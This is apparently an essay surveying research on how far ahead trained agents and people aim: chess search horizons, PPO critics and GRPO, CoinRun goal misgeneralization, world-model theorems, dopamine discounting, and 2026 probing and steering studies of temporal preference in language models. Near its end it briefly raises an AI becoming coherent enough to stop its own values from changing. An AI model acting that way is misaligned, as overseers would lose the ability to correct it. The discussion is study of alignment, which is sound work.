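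Berliner's doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), gives an example in which White's bishop is about to be trapped. The program searches three half-moves ahead, where a half-move is one move by one side, and finds that if the bishop retreats, a black pawn advances and traps it. So it first pushes a pawn to attack a knight. Black has to respond, and the bishop's retreat is now the last move in the search. The program then checks for captures, finds none that wins the bishop, and evaluates the bishop as safe. On its next turn the threat is still there, and the program looks for something else to sacrifice, probably a rook. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

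The effect can also make a program use up a real advantage too early. In another of Berliner's positions, White has a passed pawn close to promotion. Pushing it at once forces Black to give up a knight for it, and a search of three half-moves is deep enough to find this gain. Two quiet bishop moves would have forced the pawn through to become a queen without allowing that trade, but the promotion lay beyond the depth of the search. Berliner thought a program should treat such a pawn like "money in the bank" and compare the ways of using it.

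Searching further doesn't solve the problem, because it only moves the edge of the search further away. Some programmers had their programs extend a promising line by another two half-moves, which exposes threats that take one move to carry out but not threats that take longer. Berliner proposed examining the final positions as thoroughly as the earlier ones, and building in the knowledge that some advantages are worth more later.

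These chess programs are the reverse of the firm's program. They receive reward only at the end of the game, the longest return horizon chess allows, yet they play short-sightedly because their features describe little beyond the present position. They may be aiming to win and judging badly how to do it, but that reading assumes that a system's goal is whatever its score is supposed to estimate. The claim that the firm's program has no goal beyond the quarter makes the same assumption. In both cases, the program's choices depend on the score it actually computes, even if that score is a poor estimate.

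### Critics that shape a policy and then disappear

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a common way to train language models and game-playing agents, and its value function is called a critic. In a language model, the policy generates a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the critic estimates the reward still to come at each token. Training then makes a token more likely if the outcome was better than the critic estimated and less likely if it was worse. When training ends, the developers usually keep only the policy.

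A critic's features can still leave a mark on the policy. How large a mark depends on a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 in the formula that PPO uses to credit an action, as *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) describes. If $v$ is the critic's estimate and $r_t$ the reward that follows step $t$, the credit is

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma v(s_{t+1}) - v(s_t).$$

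Suppose the firm's designers train a policy this way on thirteen-week quarters, with $\gamma = 1$. Selling a patent in the first week adds one unit of profit and changes nothing else that quarter, but it lowers ten-year prospects by two units. A critic that gives prospects a weight of 0.59 therefore lowers its estimate for the rest of the quarter by about 1.2. At $\lambda = 0$, the credit for selling is $1 - 1.2 = -0.2$, so the policy learns not to sell. At $\lambda = 1$, the critic's later estimates cancel, as the forecasts did in the sum over several steps, and selling gets its true credit of +1. At $\lambda = 0.95$, if the critic's error lasts until the quarter ends, the credit is about +0.45, so training favours selling, but less strongly than it should.

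With a low $\lambda$, then, a critic that was supposed to predict only the quarter's reward can train a policy to protect the firm's ten-year prospects. The critic keeps learning too, so enough patent sales would correct its error and eventually the policy as well. Once the developers discard the critic, the policy could be left with a habit of refusing offers for patents, or with a representation of the firm's prospects that also guides unrelated decisions. Only the representation looks much like a long-term goal. Reading the old critic's weights wouldn't show which of the two the policy had learned.

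Some methods have no critic. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the policy write several replies to the same prompt and credits each reply by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) identifies memory savings as the main attraction, since a critic is often as large as the policy. For the firm, GRPO would mean running the same quarter eight times in a simulator and reinforcing the decisions made in the more profitable runs. The credit would not include an estimate of the firm's prospects unless the designers put one in the reward.

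GRPO has no critic, but *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites a result that it implicitly computes something like a value. This is expected because the average reward over a group of replies estimates the return from the prompt. But that average has no features, so it can't pass on a weight for patents or customer loyalty. A policy trained with GRPO can still learn to use such features, but only from the rewards, not from a critic's mistakes.

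Critics are still used. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when each update used a small batch of data. With larger batches, GRPO often outperformed versions of PPO that relied heavily on the critic's estimates and matched versions that relied on them lightly. On longer and more complex tasks, GRPO needed larger batches to catch up. Critics therefore seem most useful for long tasks, where their long-run features would also have the most room to influence a policy.

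In practice, a language model's critic may not predict very far ahead, even within one reply. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) finds that PPO critics distinguish one reply from another but fail to track how the expected reward changes over the course of a reply. Such a critic can favour one kind of reply over another, but it gives the policy little information about which sentence made the difference.

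### When the policy and the critic want different things

Langosco and colleagues compared a policy directly with its critic, using a CoinRun agent that ran past a moved coin to the end of the level. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, so they built levels in which the agent could walk through that wall. If the policy had pursued the positions its critic rated highest, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it after passing through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall and fell as the agent walked on.

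The policy had learned something like "go right" and the critic something like "be at the wall", but neither had learned "get the coin". The paper calls the policy's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". It also points out that a policy could learn the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value function.

This result comes from one game, and a wall that lets the agent through is an odd test because nothing in training showed either network what to do on the far side. But it does weaken the case for inferring an agent's goal from its critic. An engineer who did so here would have wrongly predicted, every time, that the agent would stop at the wall.

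In CoinRun, the policy and the critic disagreed even though they shared a network. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) notes that the two may also share parameters in language-model training to save memory. If so, features that the critic needed could remain in the policy's network after the critic's output is removed. Those features might include a ten-year forecast that the policy could use. But the CoinRun result suggests that a policy and a critic with the same features don't necessarily use them in the same way.

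### Plans that a language model writes out

A language model can also compare plans with no separate evaluator running. Suppose the firm replaces its program with a language model and asks it whether to sell the patent. The model can write that five million now would cover next year's research, that a competitor with the patent would probably enter the market in year three, and that the firm should therefore refuse. This written reasoning brings the ten-year outcome into the decision, and it could do so even if every reward in training had arrived within minutes of the action.

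The comparison happens inside the policy, so no list of weights shows how much year three counted in that decision. An engineer can still test whether it mattered by changing only the year-three forecast in the text and letting the model continue. If the decision stays the same after many such edits, the passage about year three probably did not affect it. Even if the decision changes, the test does not establish whether the model's goal is long-run profit or approval.

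The forecasts could also come from a separate model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains language models to predict how the environments in which agents work respond to their actions. It explores two designs, one with a predictor separate from the agent and one with a single model that both predicts and decides. With a separate predictor, an engineer can read and alter each forecast before the agent sees it. Like Shannon's machine, the agent would then look some steps ahead and still need a way to evaluate the situation at the end of those steps.

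Comparing plans well requires some knowledge of what they lead to. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves when an agent must have that knowledge. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, which are how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The proof assumes that the environment has at least two actions, a finite number of states that are all reachable from one another, and transition probabilities that don't change over time. The agent sees the full state and follows a deterministic policy that takes a goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, and its depth $n$ is the number of subgoals.

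Suppose that for every goal up to some depth $n$ greater than 1, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. Then anyone who can observe its choices can work out each transition probability $p$ with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method is to offer the agent bets. Say the firm wants to know how likely a sales call is to win a customer. It gives the agent a goal that can be met either by at most $k$ successes in ten calls or by more than $k$, and the agent's first action commits it to one of the two. If the true probability is 0.3, an optimal agent picks "more than $k$" for $k$ up to 2 and "at most $k$" from 3 upwards. From the switch at 3, the firm can infer that the probability is about 0.3, though the agent never stated one. With ten calls, this estimate is guaranteed to be within 0.14 of the true probability,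 and with a hundred, within 0.05.

A second theorem covers agents that are competent only at one-step goals, which require reaching a target state immediately after the first action. Even if an agent is optimal for every such goal, an observer can't use its choices to bound any transition probability. The agent only needs to know which action is most likely to reach the target. For example, an agent choosing between phoning a customer and writing to them will phone whether the chances of a sale are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. The proof uses the extreme case in which all actions have the same effects. Every policy is then optimal for one-step goals, so the agent's choices are compatible with any transition probability from 0 to 1.

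Under the theorem, such an agent doesn't need a world model, though it may have one. A world model is unnecessary there because the goals themselves concern only the next state. The theorem therefore doesn't cover every system with a one-step return horizon. For example, the approval a MONA agent receives can depend on a forecast of the next ten years.

The theorem about deeper goals may matter more for the firm. If each step is a week, thirteen-week goals can have many subgoals, and an agent that does well on a wide enough range of them must contain a fairly accurate model of what each week's actions do. Under the theorem's assumptions, one can apply that model repeatedly to forecast any number of weeks ahead, though errors may grow. So training on short goals could give an agent much of the knowledge it would need to pursue long ones. The error bound also shrinks as the goals get deeper,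 which fits Carlsmith's suggestion that longer episodes lead to better models of distant consequences.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50, and hardly improved after that. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals. But the researchers had built these agents with a learned model, so the experiment shows that observers can recover a model from an agent's choices, not that agents without a built-in model will form one.

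The theorem may not apply to the firm's program, which is trained on one fixed reward and may never be good at the range of goals that the proof requires. Real firms also can't observe everything about their situation, a difficulty that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses. Richens and colleagues stress that a policy can encode a world model without using it to plan. Their method also takes the goal as given. An observer who gives the agent a goal and watches what it does can learn how the agent's world works, but not which goal the agent would pursue if nobody gave it one.

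## What people show: short-range reward signals and long-range aims

People pursue goals that nobody gave them, and some of those goals can't be reached until after they die. Suppose an eighty-year-old woman spends her weekends blocking drainage ditches on a damaged peat bog, which needs about a century to recover. If an ecologist convinced her that blocking ditches was useless and that planting moss would work, she'd probably switch. Her choices seem to depend on an outcome she will never see.

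This is puzzling if people learn what to value from reward, because she will never receive any reward from the restored bog. It also seems at odds with most people's choices, which suggest a strong preference for earlier rewards. Even at a discount of 5% a year, a benefit a century away would keep only 0.6% of its value. She may discount the future much less than ordinary choices suggest, or the work may reward her sooner in some other way, and there is some evidence for each explanation.

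### Dopamine neurons with different horizons

Dopamine-releasing neurons in the midbrain fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. This resembles the error term in temporal difference learning, $R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$. According to *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, the brain's wiring computes this difference, with a discount factor below 1.

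The evidence comes from stimulating neurons in the nucleus accumbens, a region that sends value signals to the dopamine neurons. During a long train of pulses, the value signal stays constant at $v$ and no reward arrives, so the error should be $\gamma v - v = -(1-\gamma)v$, which would be zero without discounting. In the experiment, the dopamine response settled at a negative level, which was lower when the pulses came faster. A $\gamma$ below 1 predicts both results.

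The discount factor also differs between neurons. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, recorded dopamine neurons in mice during two tasks. Some neurons responded mainly to the prospect of immediate reward and others to reward over much longer periods. Neurons' discount factors were correlated across the two tasks, so the variation is probably a property of the cells and not just noise. In rats, *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* found that the time horizons of dopamine signals differ across the striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. They were longest in the ventral part and shortest in the dorsolateral part.

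A mixture of horizons carries information that a single horizon loses. For a neuron with a discount factor of 0.5 per second, one drop of juice in two seconds and four drops in four seconds are both worth 0.25. For a neuron with a discount factor of 0.9, the same rewards are worth 0.81 and 2.62. A circuit that receives both signals can distinguish the small early reward from the large late one. Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, also go beyond the standard algorithm, which learns only the average discounted reward.

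The mixture also changes how steeply the whole animal discounts. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, modelled an agent as a set of small learners, each with its own discount factor. Every learner discounted exponentially, but the agent as a whole discounted hyperbolically, which means steeply at first and then more and more slowly. A special case shows why. Suppose the learners' discount rates $k$ follow an exponential distribution with mean $\alpha$. The average weight on a reward at delay $t$ is then

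$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{\alpha}e^{-k/\alpha}\,e^{-kt}\,dk = \frac{1}{1+\alpha t}.$$

At long delays, the steep discounters contribute almost nothing to the average, so it depends almost entirely on those that discount slowly. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the curve starts close to ordinary discounting at $\gamma = 0.9$ but is thousands of times higher at long delays.

| Delay $t$ | Hyperbolic weight, $1/(1+0.1t)$ | Exponential weight, $0.9^t$ |
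|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.00003 |

These results don't explain the peat bog example, though. The mice and rats were waiting for rewards within an experimental session, so the results give no reason to think that any dopamine neuron has a horizon of decades. Even a neuron that hardly discounted future rewards could learn only from rewards that arrived while the animal was alive.

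### Patient agents with poor forecasts

In *Myopia and Discounting* (2017), Gabaix and Laibson derive the same hyperbolic curve for agents who don't discount the future at all but can't see distant rewards clearly. They compare these agents to a driver who mistakes a large pothole for a small one and brakes too late. The late braking doesn't show that the driver cares less about future bumps.

In the model, an agent judges a reward that is $t$ years away and has true value $u$. It knows that rewards of this kind have mean value $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_u^2$. When it imagines the reward, it gets a figure that is right on average but noisy, and the variance of the noise, $\sigma_\varepsilon^2 t$, grows in proportion to the delay. The best estimate combines the imagined figure with the known mean. Averaged over the noise, it equals

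$$\mu + D(t)\,(u-\mu), \qquad D(t) = \frac{1}{1+\alpha t}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_u^2}.$$

This is the same regression as in the firm's case when the second input is uninformative ($\rho = 0$). In that case, the weight on the noisy order book was $1/(1+s)$, where $s$ was the variance of its error. Here $s$ is $\alpha t$, so the weight falls as the reward moves further away.

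Suppose $\mu = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ per year, and the agent chooses between a reward worth 6 and a reward worth 10 that comes ten years later. If the smaller reward is available now, the agent values it at 6 and the larger one at $10/2 = 5$ on average, so it will tend to take the smaller. Twenty years earlier, it would have valued the smaller at $6/3 = 2$ and the larger at $10/4 = 2.5$ on average, and it would have planned to wait. An agent with a constant discount factor wouldn't reverse its preference this way. This agent has no wish to bind itself to its earlier plan, because its later forecasts are more accurate, although economists often read such a reversal as a failure of self-control.

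Noisy foresight looks less like discounting when the mean is not zero. If $\mu = 4$ and two rewards of 10 and 1 are both fifty years away, the agent on average estimates them at 5 and 3.5, whereas true discounting would push both estimates towards zero. The gap between the rewards shrinks from 9 to 1.5, so the agent still expects the distant future to be worth something but hardly responds to differences between distant outcomes.

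This agent is the reverse of the firm's program. Its goals cover the whole future, but its choices look short-sighted, as those of Berliner's chess programs did. In one extension of the model, the agent also uses a reward's current value as evidence of its future value, whereas the firm's program used ten-year prospects to predict the coming quarter.

Improving a forecast should reduce discounting only if the discounting came from noisy foresight rather than real impatience. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment by Blanchard and Hayden in which monkeys chose between rewards on a computer screen. In an abstract choice task, the monkeys acted as if they discounted rewards by 10% per second, which gives an effective horizon of ten seconds. In a foraging task with the same timing, the same monkeys showed very little discounting. The 10% rate therefore seems unlikely to be a fixed fact about what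 a monkey values.

There is similar evidence for people. Gabaix and Laibson report that teaching older American workers about the benefits of delaying their state pension claims reduced early retirement by four percentage points one year later. Imagining the future can also make people more patient. Peters and Büchel reported in 2010 that people discounted delayed money less steeply when reminded of events they had planned for the day it would arrive. This result supports the model less clearly than the pension study does, because a reminder of a planned holiday gives little information about what the money will be worth. The reminder might work by making the date itself more attractive.

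Gabaix and Laibson left real discounting out of their model to study the effect of noise alone, and they expect the two to coexist in people. But the model shows that a person's apparent impatience can be a misleading guide to her goal scope. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the weight on an outcome a century away is still 0.09. A perfectly patient woman with foresight of that quality, who expected nothing in particular of the next century, would give up a weekend for the bog if its recovery mattered more than eleven times as much to her as the weekend. The model assumes that the recovery matters to her and doesn't explain how a brain that learns from reward came to value a bog it would never see.

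### Approval for working on something distant

*Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, a page of notes on the forum LessWrong, includes a long exchange on this question between Steven Byrnes and Simon Skade, who posts as Towards_Keeperhood. Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who studies how to make AI safe if it works roughly the way he thinks the human brain does. The two argued from introspection and invented cases rather than experiments, but they were unusually specific about which part of the brain does what.

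In Byrnes's picture, a world model generates thoughts, including plans, and predicts what each plan would lead to. A value function then scores each thought, roughly as a weighted sum over the concepts active in it. Temporal difference learning sets the weights from past primary rewards, which come from innate drives such as hunger, pain and the wish for approval. If a thought scores high enough, the person acts on it. Otherwise, another thought replaces it.

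His example is a plan to pick the lock on a cabinet and eat the candy inside. The world model determines how strongly the concept "me eating candy" is active, and someone who doesn't believe the plan will work can't decide to expect candy. The value function has learned to give that concept a large positive weight because eating candy led to reward before. Suppose the weight is 5, and standing up while tired has a weight of −2. If candy is nearly certain within minutes, the concept might be active at 0.9, and the plan scores $4.5 - 2 = 2.5$. If the lock will take six hours, the activity might drop to 0.3 and the score to −0.5, so the person stays on the sofa.

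The value function in this example doesn't have to estimate delays or probabilities, because the concept's level of activity in the world model already reflects both. But the example makes work on the bog harder to explain. The bog's recovery in a hundred years should be a very faint part of any thought about this weekend, much too faint to outweigh cold hands and a sore back.

Byrnes answers that distant consequences seldom motivate people. They do things that people they admire would approve of, and the approval is an immediate reward. Someone saving up for a car can already enjoy telling friends about it, so saving feels good in itself and isn't just an unpleasant step towards getting the car. Once the association has formed, saving can feel good without any thought of the friends. He thinks that taking the first step of a long plan without any such approval is so rare that others find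 it suspicious. His example is earning to give, which means taking a high-paying job to donate the money. Many people who hear of it for the first time assume that the person is lying.

He allows that people with distant aims can be sincere. Someone may have come to see work on good long-term outcomes as admirable and get an immediate reward from doing it, while still truly working towards those outcomes. The woman at the bog would then get a reward every weekend for following a plan that extends for a century. This resembles the approval reward in MONA, but with admired people, who may be imaginary or dead, in place of the overseer.

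But she might work alone for years. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) models how a habit that began with other people's approval could survive their absence. While a caregiver is present, the learner receives social reward and trains an internal model to predict it. When the caregiver leaves, the model supplies the reward instead. In simulations, this kept agents from unlearning the behaviour they had been taught and helped them extend it to new situations. The simulations show that the mechanism can work, but not whether people use it.

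### Which part chooses the plan

Skade came to agree that approval probably motivates long projects. But Skade argued that the long-range optimization that makes them effective comes mainly from the world model's estimates of how well each plan would serve a goal. For example, a researcher who wants to lower the risk of catastrophe may work on the problem because role models would be pleased. But the researcher chooses plan A over plan B after estimating that A lowers the risk more, and the warm feeling about role models is the same for both.

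Feelings are also a poor guide to quantity, as Skade pointed out. Saving a thousand lives doesn't feel a thousand times better than saving one. Suppose it feels only five times as good, and compare a 1% chance of saving a thousand lives with the certainty of saving one. The long shot is worth 0.05 by feeling but 10 by expected lives, while the certain rescue is worth 1 either way. A person who acts on the calculation will take the long shot, which feeling alone would reject. Skade suggested that a value function might learn to rely on such calculations because they had worked well before. Its output would then mostly reflect the world model's estimates, and the person would be pursuing goals that the world model stores as beliefs.

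Byrnes replied that a calculation motivates people only if they already find its result attractive. The world model can predict that plan A lowers the risk of catastrophe more than plan B, but the value function is what makes lower risk good. He imagined declaring that his "utility" was the share of the world's shirts with an odd number of buttons. He could estimate that share and rank plans by it, but the ranking would not motivate him, because nothing about shirt buttons connects to his past rewards.

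Skade then described someone whose teachers had rewarded productive thinking during training. Such a person might go on enjoying that style of thought whatever goal it served, so the goal could drift away from anything that reward had shaped. Byrnes answered that primary reward continually corrects the value function, whose prediction falls when an expected reward doesn't arrive. A depressed jazz lover, for example, puts on a record, gets no pleasure from it, and learns not to bother while she feels like this. The trained thinker's habit would fade in the same way unless something still rewarded it, such as imagining a former teacher's admiration. Skade agreed that this made the original suggestion unrealistic, but still found it odd that merely imagining admiration should produce a primary reward. Skade couldn't see what advantage that had over a reward for actually impressing people, which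 the value function could learn to predict.

The two accounts are closer than they first appear. Byrnes's value function can give a positive weight to any concept, including "this plan does the most good, by my best estimate". The person then prefers whichever plan the estimate favours, as Skade described. The value function would contain a large weight on that single feature and nothing about lives or bogs. How far ahead the person aimed would depend on what the estimate was about, and could change from next week to next century without any change in the weight.

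Byrnes is right, I'd say, that some learned value has to back the estimate, and the shirt buttons make that vivid.

It's unclear whether the woman wants the bog or the approval. Her friends might admire the ditch-blocking but find moss ridiculous. If she privately believed that only moss would work and planted it anyway, that would suggest she cares about the bog itself. If she kept blocking ditches despite that belief, approval would be the better explanation. Even planting the moss wouldn't settle the question, because she may be proud of being someone who does what works, and that pride is also a reward in the present.

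### What evolution selected for

Human evolution offers another comparison with trained systems, but what it shows depends on which process is compared to training. If that process is natural selection, the case is the reverse of a short return horizon producing a ten-year goal. Selection favours genes that leave more copies over many generations, yet the people it produced mostly want things in the near future, such as sweet food, company and status.

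Byrnes instead treats evolution as the designer of the reward function and a person's lifetime as the training. In a thread that appears among Towards_Keeperhood's collected comments, he rejects the idea that a capable learner will typically settle on a complicated stand-in for reward that fails in new conditions. He argues that this idea, applied to humans 100,000 years ago, would not have predicted ice cream, video games, television or fentanyl. Nobody had learned to want these things then, but people later found them because they strongly trigger innate rewards. On this view, a good enough learner ends up pursuing what its reward function rewards, whatever it used as a guide early on.

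If so, the woman must get some reward from the bog now, which fits the explanation from approval. But natural selection complicates using her as evidence about AI, because it doesn't stop at a person's death. A grandmother who provides well for her grandchildren may have more descendants than one who doesn't, so selection could have built some concern for later generations into the reward function, much as an overseer can build a ten-year forecast into an approval reward. In Carlsmith's terms, evolution's incentivized episode lasts for many generations. People who work for outcomes after their death therefore don't show that short-range reward is enough to produce long-range aims, since the selection that shaped their rewards may not have been short-range. Wanting the approval of a group that outlives its members might help spread a person's genes, even though a peat bog itself does little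 for them.

### Learning that continues and learning that stops

Parts of the comparison with trained networks are sound. Temporal difference learning describes both the firm's program and, apparently, a circuit in the brain. The result about noisy forecasts applies to any system that combines uncertain evidence sensibly, so a network with poor long-range forecasts should also respond weakly to differences between distant outcomes, even if its goal covers those outcomes.

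The rewards for humans and language models are less alike. Byrnes thinks human social instincts can reward a person for what they are thinking, which would explain how the woman could feel approved of while alone on the moor. A language model's reward normally depends on the text it produces. Developers can reward text that expresses concern for the next century, but that isn't the same as rewarding the concern. The model also has no equivalent of the woman's imagined audience unless training happens to create one.

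An even larger difference is that people keep learning. Byrnes relies on this when he argues that "goal misgeneralization usually corrects itself". An agent that wrongly expects a plan to be rewarding will try it, get less reward than expected, and lower its estimate. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin would probably have improved with more training on levels with moved coins. But the researchers had stopped training it, so it couldn't learn from its mistakes. Most language models are in a similar position once developers release them with fixed weights. Byrnes points out in his *Shortform* that a deployed model receives no reinforcement-learning reward, except perhaps from occasional tests or users' ratings.

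Continued learning doesn't correct every mistake, either. Byrnes makes exceptions for actions that can't be undone and for situations that the agent deliberately avoids. The second exception can cover a lot. If the firm's program wrongly scores a patent sale below a refusal, it refuses and never observes the profitable quarter that would have corrected the score. An agent soon finds out about plans it overrates, because it tries them, but it can keep underrating a plan indefinitely unless it sometimes acts against its own estimates. Skade raised another case, where an AI becomes coherent enough to stop its own values from changing. Byrnes agreed that this matters and counted it among the actions that can't be undone.

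The woman at the bog will never see a result from 2125 that confirms or corrects her feelings about the work, but the reward she gets in the meantime can still change them. If Byrnes is right, her commitment would fade if she stopped both receiving approval and imagining it, though an internal model like the one in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulations might delay that for years. A network with fixed weights that had acquired the same aim in training wouldn't need continued reward to keep it, because nothing that happened after training would weaken it.

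## Time horizons measured inside language models

Researchers can inspect every number inside an open language model, whereas nobody can look inside the woman at the bog to see whether she wants the bog or the approval. An engineer could record the numbers inside the firm's model as it decides whether to sell the patent, change some of them, and see whether the decision changes. Three studies from 2026 used methods of this kind, two to look for time horizons and one to look for a value signal.

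A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, on these activations. If the probe can distinguish unseen sentences about next week from those about the next decade, the activations contain that information, though the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs and checking whether its answers change. In all three studies, researchers trained only probes and left the language model's weights unchanged.

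### Reading a horizon from activations

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, studied Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small 36-layer model with no separate reasoning stage. They trained their main probe on questions that offer a short-term and a long-term answer without mentioning time, such as whether an organization should focus on firefighting and troubleshooting or on building its culture and capabilities. The probe's accuracy on held-out questions peaked at 99.2%, at layer 26, while probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance. The main probe still scored above 95% on questions that do mention time, such as a choice between products to ship this quarter and technologies that will matter in 20 years.

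The probe may be detecting something broader than time, though. Its accuracy was already about 80% at the first layer, before the network had processed the words much, so much of the contrast is probably a difference in vocabulary.

Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, went the other way. They trained probes on questions with explicit time words, in the larger Qwen3-32B, and then tested them on questions without any. Their simplest probe subtracts the average activations for short-term answers from the average for long-term ones,

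$$d = \mu_{\text{long}} - \mu_{\text{short}},$$

and classifies a new answer by how far it lies along $d$. It was right for 96% of held-out answers with time words and 77% of answers without them. The best of the other probes managed 99% and 84%.

These probes therefore probably learned, in part, the words for time. Mráz and Shenk also warn that long-term answers tend to be more abstract and short-term ones more urgent, so $d$ may also encode those contrasts. In one of their pairs, the short-term response to a system failure is to contain the damage, and the long-term response is to redesign the architecture to prevent a recurrence. A probe could tell these two apart by urgency without representing time.

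Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested whether a model distinguishes a decade from a century, which a two-way probe also can't show. They wrote 4,588 investment questions, most with a stated time horizon between one second and five centuries, and looked for the direction along which the model's activations varied most. The horizons fell in order along it, from seconds to centuries. The direction reversed between parts of the prompt and settled only at the end of the user's message. At that point, activations for questions where the model would choose the sooner option still overlapped with those for questions where it would choose the later one. The two groups separated over the next few tokens, as the model's turn began. So the model stably encoded the time horizon slightly before it encoded which option it would pick.

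The researchers looked for the parts responsible using activation patching, which copies one component's activity from a run on one question into a run on another and measures how much the answer changes. Across 71 pairs of questions, the attention part of layer 24, which moves information between tokens, had the largest effect. Replacing its activity removed more than half of the difference between the two answers. Together with the probes and two approximations to patching that need less compute, these results suggested that the parts responsible were in layers 17 to 35.

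The same part of layer 24 also stood out when the model only had to classify goals, such as cooking dinner for the family or becoming a top chef in the city, as short-term or long-term. Because this task involved no payoffs, that part of the layer may handle information about time in general, or even just the choice between two possible answers, rather than a preference for later rewards.

### A deadline that didn't affect the choice

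Although the model encodes horizons in order, it often failed to follow them in the investment test. It could choose \$20,000 in six months or a larger sum, between \$100,000 and \$500,000, in ten years, and the prompt told it to pick the option with the greatest benefit for a stated horizon. When that horizon was between one and five years, only the smaller sum would arrive in time, but the model chose the larger one 47 to 53% of the time.

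The model was mostly picking whichever option came first, which made its choices look random. When the researchers swapped the order of the two options, it almost always changed its answer.

| Stated horizon | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507: chose the ten-year sum | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507: same answer after a swap | Claude Opus 4.7: chose the ten-year sum | GPT-5.4: chose the ten-year sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
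| 6 months | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 47% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 50% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 53% | 6% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

With no stated horizon, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 picked the ten-year sum 96% of the time, and the order of the options made little difference. So it had a fairly stable default in favour of the larger, later payoff. It also had an ordered scale of horizons, but it couldn't reliably use the scale to decide when the default was a mistake. An engineer who assumed that the model decided by this scale would have been wrong for every horizon from one to five years.

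Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the same 960 questions to 29 other models. Only commercial frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose the sum that would arrive in time on at least 95% of the questions. Most open models with about 4 billion parameters or fewer did so on less than half of them.

The paper attributes the Claude models' success to a crude cutoff at ten years rather than to reasoning about the deadline. The switch at ten years is weak evidence for this, because the larger sum arrives after exactly ten years and a perfect reasoner would switch at the same point. The results at horizons of 20 and 50 years are better evidence. Both sums arrive in time at those horizons and the larger is plainly better, yet the answers of two smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, began to depend on which option was presented first.

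### Discount rates that depend on the question

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave several models a 27-item questionnaire that psychologists use to measure patience. Each item offers a smaller sum today or a larger one after a delay. They fitted a hyperbolic curve to the answers, which gives a sum $D$ days away a weight of $1/(1+kD)$. The rate $k$ was 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B and 0.0016 for Qwen3-8B, a Gemini model and a Claude model, compared with 0.013 for people in an earlier study. At these rates, \$100 a year away is worth \$52 today to Qwen3-4B and \$17 to a typical person.

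The models looked much less patient when the researchers varied the later sum to find where each answer switched. Qwen3-4B's median $k$ was now 0.018, and individual items gave values as high as 0.657. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, it often kept choosing the immediate sum even when the later one was twenty times as large. It chose \$31 today over \$620 in a week, which implies a $k$ above 2.7.

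In another set of runs, the researchers asked the model to answer as a heroin patient, a group for which they had human data. It preferred \$47 now to \$924 in 160 days. It then accepted \$925, even though the paragraph of reasoning before that choice still argued for the \$47.

A model like this doesn't seem to have a single discount rate. Even a stable rate would be a poor measure of goal scope. Anyone who can safely invest at 10% a year should take \$100 now over \$105 next year, however much they care about the distant future, because the \$100 would grow to \$110 by then.

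### Steering towards sooner or later

The two studies of time horizons also tried to change the models' choices. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a vector made from their probe's direction at various layers and strengths. They measured the effect as the average difference in log probability between the long-term and short-term answers. The best setting, at layer 22, raised this difference from 0.17 to 1.39, which multiplied the odds of the long-term answer by about 3.4 ($e^{1.22} \approx 3.4$). If the two answers were the only possibilities, the probability of the long-term one would have risen from about 54% to 80%.

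Steering also changed open-ended answers. One prompt asked what a team should focus on when it faces a major organizational challenge. Steering towards the long term produced advice about resilience and shared purpose, while steering towards the short term produced advice about deadlines and immediate communication. In early trials, a slightly stronger vector made the text incoherent.

The vector had the most effect at layers 19 to 22 and much less at layer 26, where the probe was most accurate. An engineer who chose where to intervene by probe accuracy would therefore have picked a poor layer, and might have concluded that the model hardly used the information.

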